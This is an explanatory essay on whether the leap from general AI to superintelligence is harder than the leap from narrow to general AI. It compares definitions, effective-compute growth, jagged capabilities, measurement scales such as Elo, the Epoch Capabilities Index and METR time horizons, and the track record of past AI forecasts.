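# How hard is the step from general AI to superintelligence? Why the history of AI progress does not settle it

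## Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence

Researchers commonly sort artificial intelligence into three levels. Narrow AI performs well at one task or a small family of tasks. Examples include chess programs and AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Artificial general intelligence (AGI, or simply general AI) performs about as well as a typical human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

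The first leap is from narrow AI to general AI, and the second is from general AI to superintelligence. Forecasters disagree about which is larger. Nobody has yet made the second leap, so forecasters infer its size from the record of AI progress, the evolution of the human brain, the history of other technologies, and trends in research costs. Whatever the evidence, the answer also depends on how a forecaster defines general AI, superintelligence and "hard".

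### Where the second leap starts and ends

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would outdo humans at every intellectual activity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea in 2014 under the name superintelligence. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), which traces this history, defines superintelligence by comparing it with individuals, "the best human brains".

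*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report published in June, chose a much more distant endpoint. It defines AGI as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI as outperforming large groups of experts. Its example is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. Even with only 10,000 experts, that means more than 100,000 expert-years of work in about one year. The report fixes the technology at 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve; without a cut-off, the experts could first build a superintelligence and then give it the problem. A single ASI could also be a collective, made up of millions of copies working in parallel.

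Comparing a machine with individuals can give a different result from comparing it with groups. A machine could outperform every living physicist individually and still produce less physics than the whole profession, whose members divide the work and check each other's results.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre instead changes where the step to superintelligence begins. In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he reserves "full" AGI for a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, which no single person can do. He defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms collective human expertise. He also doubts that there is any one "human level", because people's abilities differ so widely in any given kind of work.

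A machine that matches top experts at every cognitive task but does not surpass them has only just become general AI on Aguirre's scale, and the second leap has not begun. Genewein and colleagues would put the same machine between AGI and ASI, with part of the second leap already done. Two authors can therefore disagree about how large the second leap is while agreeing on every fact about what machines can do.

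Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction, have separate names for the two possible endpoints. *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, uses "superhuman" for AI that is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals, though perhaps only mildly, and "superintelligent" for AI that no person or real-world group can compete with in any domain of practical importance.

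Definitions of general AI vary just as much. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, lists eight definitions in current use. It also cites a survey of AI researchers in which two descriptions of machines doing human work produced median forecasts 69 years apart. The report concludes that definitions explain some of the disagreement about AGI, but that people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

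### Three senses of "hard"

A leap can be hard because the system must become much better (capability distance), because the improvement takes a lot of work (research effort), or because it takes many years (calendar time). An invented example shows how a leap can be hard in one of these senses but not in another.

Suppose five programmers spend ten years taking a chess program from beginner's level to that of a good club player, a gain of 1,000 rating points. A company then puts 200 engineers on the program, and in two years they add another 1,000 points and reach grandmaster level. The second stage is as hard as the first if difficulty means capability distance (1,000 points each time), eight times as hard if it means research effort (400 person-years against 50), and one-fifth as hard if it means calendar time (two years against ten).

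Chess has a rating scale, but intelligence in general has no agreed unit, so even the size of the gap in capability between general AI and superintelligence is disputed.

### Effective compute

Calendar time is easy to misread because the resources behind AI grow so quickly. Researchers often track these resources as effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. A new method that gets the same result with half as much computation counts as a doubling of the hardware. Genewein and colleagues build their estimate from three growth factors.

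- Hardware: the computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times a year for six decades.
- Spending: investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the last decade.
- Algorithms: the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen about threefold a year. One measure is the cost of training a model to match AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set a record in 2012.

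Multiplying these gives 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which the paper rounds down to tenfold a year and calls conservative. One estimate it cites puts algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year, which would raise the product to 22.5. At tenfold a year, effective compute grows ten-billion-fold in a decade.

Suppose that the leap from general AI to superintelligence needs a thousand times more effective compute (an arbitrary number) than the world has when general AI arrives. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the leap takes three years. If it grows only 1.5 times a year, because only hardware prices are improving, the leap takes seventeen. The problem is equally difficult in both cases, but resources grow at different rates.

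With steady tenfold annual growth, each year's effective compute is about nine times that of all earlier years combined. A one-year leap could therefore use more effective compute than the whole previous history of the field, so even a short leap may take enormous effort. But effective compute is an imperfect measure of effort, because it includes gains from better algorithms, which are themselves a product of research.

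Genewein and colleagues leave open how much capability a given amount of effective compute produces. If capabilities grow in proportion to effective compute, they will grow exponentially. If each equal step in capability requires multiplying effective compute by a constant factor, the same tenfold growth yields only linear progress.

### Jagged capabilities

The capabilities of real AI systems are jagged, which means that one system can be superhuman at some tasks and below human level at others. These systems have therefore not followed the order that the three levels suggest, from narrow to general to superhuman.

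Hendrycks and colleagues measured this in 2025 with tests adapted from human psychology. They scored models in ten areas, each worth 10 percent of the total. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 57 percent overall. It got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

Models have improved greatly since then, and the unevenness remains. In November 2026 AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem 167 years old, as VentureBeat reported in *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). The same month brought three sets of results on more ordinary work:

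- Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, gave 18 models elementary questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer every variant of a question correctly on every run, their average fell to 85.8 percent.
- On ShellBench, a set of 100 everyday jobs such as reconciling expenses and booking venues, the best of twelve models finished 62.5 percent, according to Faisal (2026), in *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks*.
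- The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, among them Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

The scores behind the mug-counting result overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues started only from questions that at least one of five trial models had got wrong at least once. Of the remaining errors, 73 percent were in visual perception. The best five models could solve every group of related questions at least some of the time, so their problem is more unreliability than missing ability.

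AI ability is also jagged within single subjects. In August 2026, days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, the mathematician Timothy Gowers argued in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that language models were still not better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics. If they were, he reasoned, their speed would have produced a flood of results. He expected this to change quickly, and by November VentureBeat was describing a steady stream of solved conjectures.

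A small experiment shows one way jaggedness can arise. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small language model on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. The model solved 99.9 percent of randomly scrambled boards it had never seen, but it failed on a board one move from completion and on a finished board, where it only had to stop. Only about one in three million random boards lies within 20 moves of the solution, so the training data contained almost none of the puzzles that people find easiest. Frontier models train on far broader data, so the experiment does not establish why they miscount mugs.

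Because AI skills are jagged, part of the second leap may take place before the first is over. If general AI requires human-level performance on most tasks, its arrival date depends on the skills that lag behind. By then the leading skills may be far above any human's, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. The rest of the second leap would consist of raising the lagging skills from ordinary to superhuman, and progress in the leading skills is weak evidence about how long that takes.

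### Whether general AI already exists

Jaggedness also explains why people disagree about whether the first leap is complete. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had specified a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Even on a single test, a model's score can depend on the software around it. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

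Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates general AI to the first large language models. In an interview for Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, he distinguished generality from level of intelligence: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the early language models were general but not very good. Joscha Bach, another AGI researcher Musser interviewed, replied that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet first. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, applied OpenAI's economic definition and found that AI clearly does not meet it, because for most jobs, employers would still not prefer the AI. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, set the threshold at the level of most human experts on most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer, and called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" there.

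Huang gave a definition on another occasion, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved. He was referring to an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. R&D World reported that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. On that view, general AI already exists but is still very far from matching a large organisation.

### Two views of the second leap

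On one view, the step from general AI to superintelligence is smaller than the step from narrow AI to general AI. The hard part is building a machine that can reason and learn across many domains. After that, more computing power, more copies, greater speed and AI's own contributions to AI research take it past the human level, which has no special significance for a machine. Ben Goertzel, who helped to establish AGI as a research field, told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". People who hold this view expect the remaining obstacles to be overcome as earlier ones were. *But aren’t there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, on Yudkowsky and Soares's site, gives the examples of drawing, talking and writing code, which machines once could not do and now can.

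On the other view, the second leap is at least as large as the first. The gap between an ordinary person and the best experts is wide, and AI Impacts found in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* that machines often took decades to cross it. On the stricter definitions, a superintelligence must outperform organisations as well as the best experts, and each further advance may require more research than the last. Sudden jumps in technology have been rare. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, also by AI Impacts, reviews the reasons for expecting AGI to be an exception and judges them uncompelling, "but not decisively so".

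## Measuring the size of a leap in intelligence

To compare two leaps in intelligence, a forecaster needs a scale with equal steps throughout. Most measures of ability are only ordinal, meaning that they rank performers without showing how far apart they are. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, because the runner-up may finish a tenth of a second behind the winner and ten seconds ahead of third place. An interval scale has equal steps, so a rise from 10 °C to 20 °C is the same size as a rise from 20 °C to 30 °C. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense, as it does for length but not for degrees Celsius.

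Suppose three AI systems take the same test. The first gets 50 percent of the answers wrong, the second 10 percent and the third 1 percent. The first step is much larger in points gained (40 against 9). The second is larger in terms of error rates, which fall fivefold and then tenfold. The steps are nearly equal in terms of the odds of a right answer, which rise from 1 to 1, to 9 to 1, to 99 to 1, multiplying by 9 and then by 11. The choice of measure depends on its purpose, not on the test results. A student who needs marks would count points, and an airline that needs to avoid failures would compare error rates.

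Brain size has the same problem. The encephalization quotient compares an animal's brain size with the typical size for its body weight. The blogger Scott Alexander gives values of 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). The step from chimpanzee to human is larger if we subtract these values (5 against 2), but the step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger if we divide them (fivefold against threefold). Alexander wrote that he did not know which method to use.

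He met the same difficulty with brain volumes. In a sample of 46 men, volumes ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread of 450. A large chimpanzee brain is about 500, so the smallest human brain in the sample is about 550 larger, a gap similar to the spread among the men. The ratios differ more, since the largest human brain is 1.4 times the size of the smallest, which is 2.1 times the size of the chimpanzee's. Brain size is also only a rough proxy for intelligence.

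### Test scores and chess ratings

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, and the score is usually the percentage that a system gets right. No system can score above 100 percent, so one that is slightly better than the test requires gets the same score as one that is vastly better. The best models in Kelly and colleagues' exam of elementary questions scored 96 to 98 percent, already close to the maximum. Mistakes in the answer key lower that maximum. If 2 percent of the official answers are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores 98 percent.

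A harder test only raises the highest level of ability that can be measured, and above human level the people who write it may not know the answers. This is less of a problem in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof that no person has found, but few other fields have a similar way to check answers.

Elo ratings, which the chess world uses, have no fixed maximum because they compare players with one another. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the formula for the player's expected score per game (with a draw counting as half a point) is:

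expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Two players with equal Elo ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A 200-point lead raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.76, and a 400-point lead raises it to 0.91. The same lead gives the same expected score anywhere on the scale, so a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds between beginners or between grandmasters.

Equal gaps in chess ratings mean equal odds of winning, but not necessarily equal gaps in understanding or equal work to improve. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most chess experts believe, two nearly perfect players will draw almost every game, and their ratings will be close even if one sees much further ahead. Games against people also stop being informative once a machine is far stronger. A person rated 1,000 points below it can expect to score the equivalent of about three wins in a thousand games.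 Chess programs took decades to climb from beginner level past the best human players, and the ratings of the strongest programs are now based on games between machines. This kind of rating also requires an opponent, which most work, such as diagnosing patients or writing contracts, doesn't have.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. Each model has an ability A, and each benchmark has a difficulty B and a slope s, which reflects how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones.

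expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − B)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. A computer searches for the values of A, B and s that best reproduce all the published results. Two models that never took the same test can still be placed on the same scale if results from other models connect their tests. When old benchmarks become too easy, Epoch can extend the scale upwards by adding harder ones.

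This is the Elo formula with a benchmark in place of the opponent. At a slope of 1, going from 50 to 90 percent takes 2.2 units of ability and going from 90 to 99 percent takes 2.4, so the two steps in the error-rate example are nearly equal on the index. That result comes from the curve Epoch chose. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently.

The zero and the unit of the scale are also conventions. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on the ECI, but because the zero is a convention, this does not mean that GPT-5 is 15 percent more capable. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the index can combine many benchmarks because its units aren't tied to anything external, which also makes them hard to interpret. No ECI score marks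 the level of the best human, let alone that of a superintelligence.

Even so, people use differences between ECI scores to make claims about the speed of progress. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the evaluation organisation METR used the ECI when it estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace. Calling progress "twice as fast" makes sense only if a point gained this year represents as much improvement as a point gained two years ago.

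### Human working time

METR's own scale uses a unit that everyone understands. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

- Skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
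- A model attempts each task six times.
- METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50 percent.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not the time a model spends on them, which is usually much less than a person would need. A thousand separate one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

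GPT-4 has an estimated time horizon of 4 minutes, according to Nguyen and Fithian. On METR's original plot, the horizon of the leading models doubled every four months, or grew eightfold in a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially.

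Hours are not an interval scale of ability, even though they have a true zero and can be multiplied. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 earlier tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that it rose fairly steadily over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published trend almost exactly. METR's curve may therefore be a better measure of ability on this set of tasks than of hours.

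The time horizon estimates are also uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 on the earlier tasks as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent and changed those for older models less.

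The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, while a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a bias that could make the doubling time wrong as well.

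A horizon also applies only to the kind of work that METR tests. In January, one of the method's main developers wrote for METR (2026) that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen. The November update also included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

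The scale stops working above human level because a task that no human can do has no human completion time. Mathematicians have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, so nobody can say how long a proof would take a person. This problem already affects tasks that humans can do. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR had no valid human times for 29 percent of the tasks, often because too few people had succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead. All the completion times for a set of superhuman tasks would be guesses.

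The METR developer also mentions an argument that general AI would have an infinite time horizon. People can keep working on a project for as long as it takes, so a machine that matched them on tasks of every length would have no length at which its success rate fell to half. If this is right, the horizon reaches infinity at the end of the first leap and cannot measure the second. The doubling time would also have to shorten at some point on the way, and forecasts are very sensitive to how it does. In the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, different assumptions about this shortening alone move the predicted arrival of fully automated coding between 2028 and 2050.

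### Has progress accelerated?

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had sped up and found that the answer depended on the metric. It used four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write programs to solve unusual machine-learning problems. For each metric, Epoch fitted eight curves to the earlier results, from a straight line to a hyperbola, and checked how well each curve predicted later results, mainly those within the next six months.

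Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration. On those three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit the data nearly as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. On the fourth metric, WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit best.

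Epoch suggests that WeirdML V2 is different because it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not trained for. The benchmark also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace is hard to detect. The other three metrics rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

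Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on whether it is measured on a logarithmic scale. A time horizon that starts at one hour and doubles every year goes to two, four and eight hours. The yearly gains grow from one hour to two to four, which looks like acceleration, but on a logarithmic scale they are equal and progress is steady. Epoch found that growth in time horizons has sped up even on a logarithmic scale, which is a stronger finding than acceleration in hours.

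### Superintelligence as a multiple of the human gap

None of these scales has a mark for superintelligence. In *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project define one using the gap between the median professional in a field and the best one. To count as superintelligent, an AI must be twice that far above the best professional at every cognitive task.

They measure the gap in logarithms, so "twice as far" means squaring a ratio. If the best professional's work is worth 10 times the median's, the superintelligence's must be worth 100 times the best and 1,000 times the median. If the best is worth only 3 times the median, the figures are 9 and 27. A roughly threefold disagreement about how much more the best professional's work is worth than the median's becomes a 37-fold disagreement about where superintelligence begins. For AI researchers, they also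 describe the rule as "2 doublings more", which gives the same answer only when the best person is worth exactly four times the median. If the best person is worth eight times the median, squaring puts the threshold at 64 times the best person, while "2 doublings more" puts it at 32.

A forecaster could measure the gap in a field with ratings. Elo is already logarithmic, so if the median chess professional were rated 2,500 and the best 2,850, superintelligence at chess would begin 700 points higher, at 3,550. With a median of 2,300, it would begin at 3,950, so it matters who counts as a professional. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the researchers of a single company as the reference group when they define a superintelligent AI researcher, and the whole field when they define general superintelligence.

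Most professions have no such rating. The authors propose comparing people's skill at the relevant cognitive tasks, which they roughly equate with the value of a person's labour. Pay, speed and output would each give a different ratio, and the ratio is infinite if the best person solves problems that the median person never could. The gap also depends on how many people work in a field, since the best of a million is likely to be further above the median than the best of a thousand. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a disclaimer that their forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from.

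By definition, superintelligence is three gaps above the median professional on this yardstick, and two of those gaps lie above the best human. But the yardstick cannot measure the first leap, from narrow to general AI, to compare it with this one. A chess program's legal work is worth nothing, and zero has no logarithm, so the distance comes out as infinite.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

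In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the idea of a single scale from human intelligence to superintelligence. People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern in a single number, *g*, or general intelligence. Pinker accepts *g* as a measure of differences between people, but he compares it to a magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a better engine may well have a better sound system too, but the rating does not explain how engines work, and nobody could use it to design a "supervehicle".

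He adds that if superintelligence meant very high IQ scores, it would have existed since the 1970s, when simple programs could recall strings of digits far better than any person. He thinks "superintelligence" is like "superpower", a word for a list of imagined abilities that share no single mechanism.

The writer Sarah Constantin argued that *g* accounts for much of the variation in test results and correlates with physical features of the brain, so it might remain meaningful well above the highest level yet seen in people. Aaronson's reply does not depend on *g*. He wrote that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have asked why anyone would expect one device to play music, send messages and do calculations, yet the general-purpose computer does all of them. He would recognise superintelligence in a machine that exceeded the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding and insight by as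 much as von Neumann exceeded an average person.

Forecasters can also accept Pinker's point about mechanisms and still make forecasts. A consumer price index averages the prices of many unrelated goods, and it is useful even though it doesn't measure a single underlying thing. Similarly, an average over many tasks can show whether AI is improving and how fast.

The Legg–Hutter score extends this idea by averaging over every task that a computer could in principle simulate. Genewein and colleagues use it as a formal basis for their definitions of general AI and superintelligence. For each task, let V be the system's expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. The score is the sum of 2^(−K) × V over all tasks. Each extra bit of description halves a task's weight, so simple tasks count most.

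Such a score covers systems far above human level, and it has a theoretical maximum, which an idealised agent called AIXI would reach. But nobody can calculate the score, because there are infinitely many tasks and no general method can find the shortest program for each. The weights also depend on the programming language used to write the descriptions. Genewein and colleagues take from the score the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum, but do not use it literally. They suggest one could restrict the average to tasks of human interest, or give those tasks more weight.

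Any practical average needs such weights, and they can decide which leap is larger. In an invented example with two kinds of work, one easy to check and the other dependent on judgement, a narrow system scores 90 on the first and 0 on the second, a general system 100 and 60, and a superintelligence 200 and 80. With equal weights, the averages are 45, 80 and 140, so the leap from general system to superintelligence is larger (60 against 35). If judgement counts for 90 percent, the averages are 9, 64 and 92, and the leap from narrow to general system is larger (55 against 28). Two forecasters who agree on every score could therefore rank the leaps differently because they value the two kinds of work differently.

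## Past judgments of what would be hard for AI

Because intelligence has no agreed scale, most forecasters rely on judgement. They look at what machines cannot yet do and estimate how hard it will be to achieve. Researchers have made such estimates since the 1950s, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to check the estimates against what happened.

### Early optimism

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Many writers date this prediction to 1965, including RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020), but it already appears in a 1960 book of his lectures. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) traced early forecasts to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project and found the claim milder in context. Simon expected people to keep an advantage in face-to-face service and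 in jobs with rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment. He was still wrong about what machines would be able to do by 1980. In 1957 he had also predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years, but it took forty years for a computer to beat the champion.

In 1962, I. J. Good, who described the "ultraintelligent machine", forecast both the step to human-level AI and the step beyond it. He reasoned that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but that our ancestors had human form for only the last million or so. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's potential would cost many times more, but one with the baby Newton's potential would cost only a small percentage more than that, so the second step would be tiny. He guessed that all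 this would happen by 1978. Good got the date wrong, but we can learn little from his mistake about the size of the second step, because by 1978 nobody had built a machine with even an ordinary baby's potential.

Famous forecasts come from the boldest people in a field. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in which 27 percent expected adult human-level machines within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent in more than 50. By most definitions, general AI did not exist in 2022, so the largest group was right. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising machines with average human intelligence in three to eight years and genius a few months later. Minsky denied saying it, so this famous quotation may be invented.

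### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called the mistake behind much of this optimism the first-step fallacy. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus explains in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) that limited early success is not a valid basis for predicting final success. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared AI researchers to someone who thinks that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

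Early progress on a problem can mislead researchers about how long the rest will take. A team that spends two years on what it believes is a tenth of a problem will expect to finish in another eighteen years. But the tenth is a guess, because nobody has measured the rest, and the method that worked so far may not work further on. In the 1980s, for example, companies invested in expert systems, programs that apply rules written by human specialists. By 1986, one of them was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. But the programs often failed in unfamiliar situations, because the specialists relied on common sense that they had never written down.

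Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, revived the argument for the era of deep learning. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, described four fallacies that lead to overconfidence:

- People treat progress on a narrow task as progress towards general intelligence.
- They assume that what is easy for a person is easy for a machine.
- They name programs and tests after human abilities, such as "reading comprehension", and then credit the machine with the ability.
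- They assume that intelligence needs no body.

Melanie Mitchell's examples of the first-step fallacy were claims that the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and the language model GPT-3 were first steps towards something larger. Deep Blue and Watson did not lead to anything close to general AI, but some people now call later models of the same kind as GPT-3 general AI. An argument that commits the first-step fallacy may still have a true conclusion.

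Pessimists can make the same mistake. Someone who argues that the step from general AI to superintelligence must take many decades because the step to general AI took about seventy years also assumes a fixed ratio between a known duration and an unknown one.

### What happened to Mitchell's examples

Mitchell opened with three technologies that had proved harder than people expected: self-driving cars, conversational companions and housekeeping robots. Several companies had promised self-driving cars for 2020. By January 2026 they were on the road and much safer than human drivers, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. They learned differently from people, however. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* points out that a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's cars had logged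 millions of hours by August 2025 and were still working towards driving on motorways and in snow.

Conversational AI arrived in less than two years. *If Anyone Builds It* recounts that ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and became the fastest-growing consumer application up to that time. Housekeeping robots have still not arrived, and METR's two-minute time horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen suggests they were far off at the start of 2026.

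Predictions about common sense are harder to judge. Mitchell wrote in 2021 that no one knew how to give it to machines, and she left open whether larger networks and more data would be enough. Scaling up in this way, with further training, has since produced models that answer nearly all of the elementary questions described earlier, though not reliably. Mitchell also cited, as an example of optimism, a 2008 prediction by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg that human-level AI would arrive by the mid-2020s. His date now looks about right unless "human-level" is defined strictly, in which case it looks early.

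### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests fairly easily, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. He attributed this to evolution. Natural selection has been refining animals' perception and movement for up to a billion years, so people use these skills without noticing the work involved. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and it feels difficult because people do it slowly, consciously and badly.

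Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, argues that people judge a task's difficulty by how much individuals differ at it. Seeing and walking look easy because almost everyone can do them, while research mathematics looks hard because few people can. His forecasting rule is that the more the best people outperform the typical person after equal training, the sooner AI should automate the task. In December 2024 he expected AI to automate software engineering, art such as novels, and abstract reasoning in mathematics and science early, and surgery, plumbing and car repair late.

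Narayanan replies that nobody has tested the paradox, and that it reflects which problems researchers choose to discuss. Noughts and crosses is easy for both people and machines, and predicting share prices is hard for both, so neither attracts much interest. If we ignore such tasks, the rest are easy for one side and hard for the other, so selection alone produces a pattern. He also notes that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until it improved dramatically around 2012. The main ideas behind that advance existed before Moravec's book, but researchers had not yet run them on graphics chips.

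A version of the paradox did precede the evidence. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, listed pattern recognition, judgement and insight as unusually difficult for computers. He suggested that these tasks might need a new kind of machine in which groups of components perform each function together, much as they do in a neural network. He was right about what would be hard, but in the same year he said he confidently expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years, which turned out to be too soon.

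Erdil's list is a better test because he published it before the results were known. As he expected, mathematics has since advanced very quickly and physical work has lagged. His prediction about novels matches the evidence less well. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, August 2026), the forecaster Ajeya Cotra still described AI agents' writing as poor.

Narayanan explains the order differently, suggesting that AI improves fastest where it can check millions of its own attempts. A chess program can check at once whether it has won, but no program can tell which of a million legal arguments are good. Both accounts fit the rapid progress in mathematics. They lead to different expectations for skills such as legal argument and fiction, which are recent in evolutionary terms and vary greatly between people, but which a computer cannot mark. AI's weak writing favours Narayanan's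 account, though one skill is thin evidence, and neither account predicts when AI will acquire a given skill.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group paid professional forecasters to predict AI scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9 percent. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by 30 June 2022, but the result was 50.3 percent (Steinhardt 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). They had expected just over 50 percent in 2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly early.

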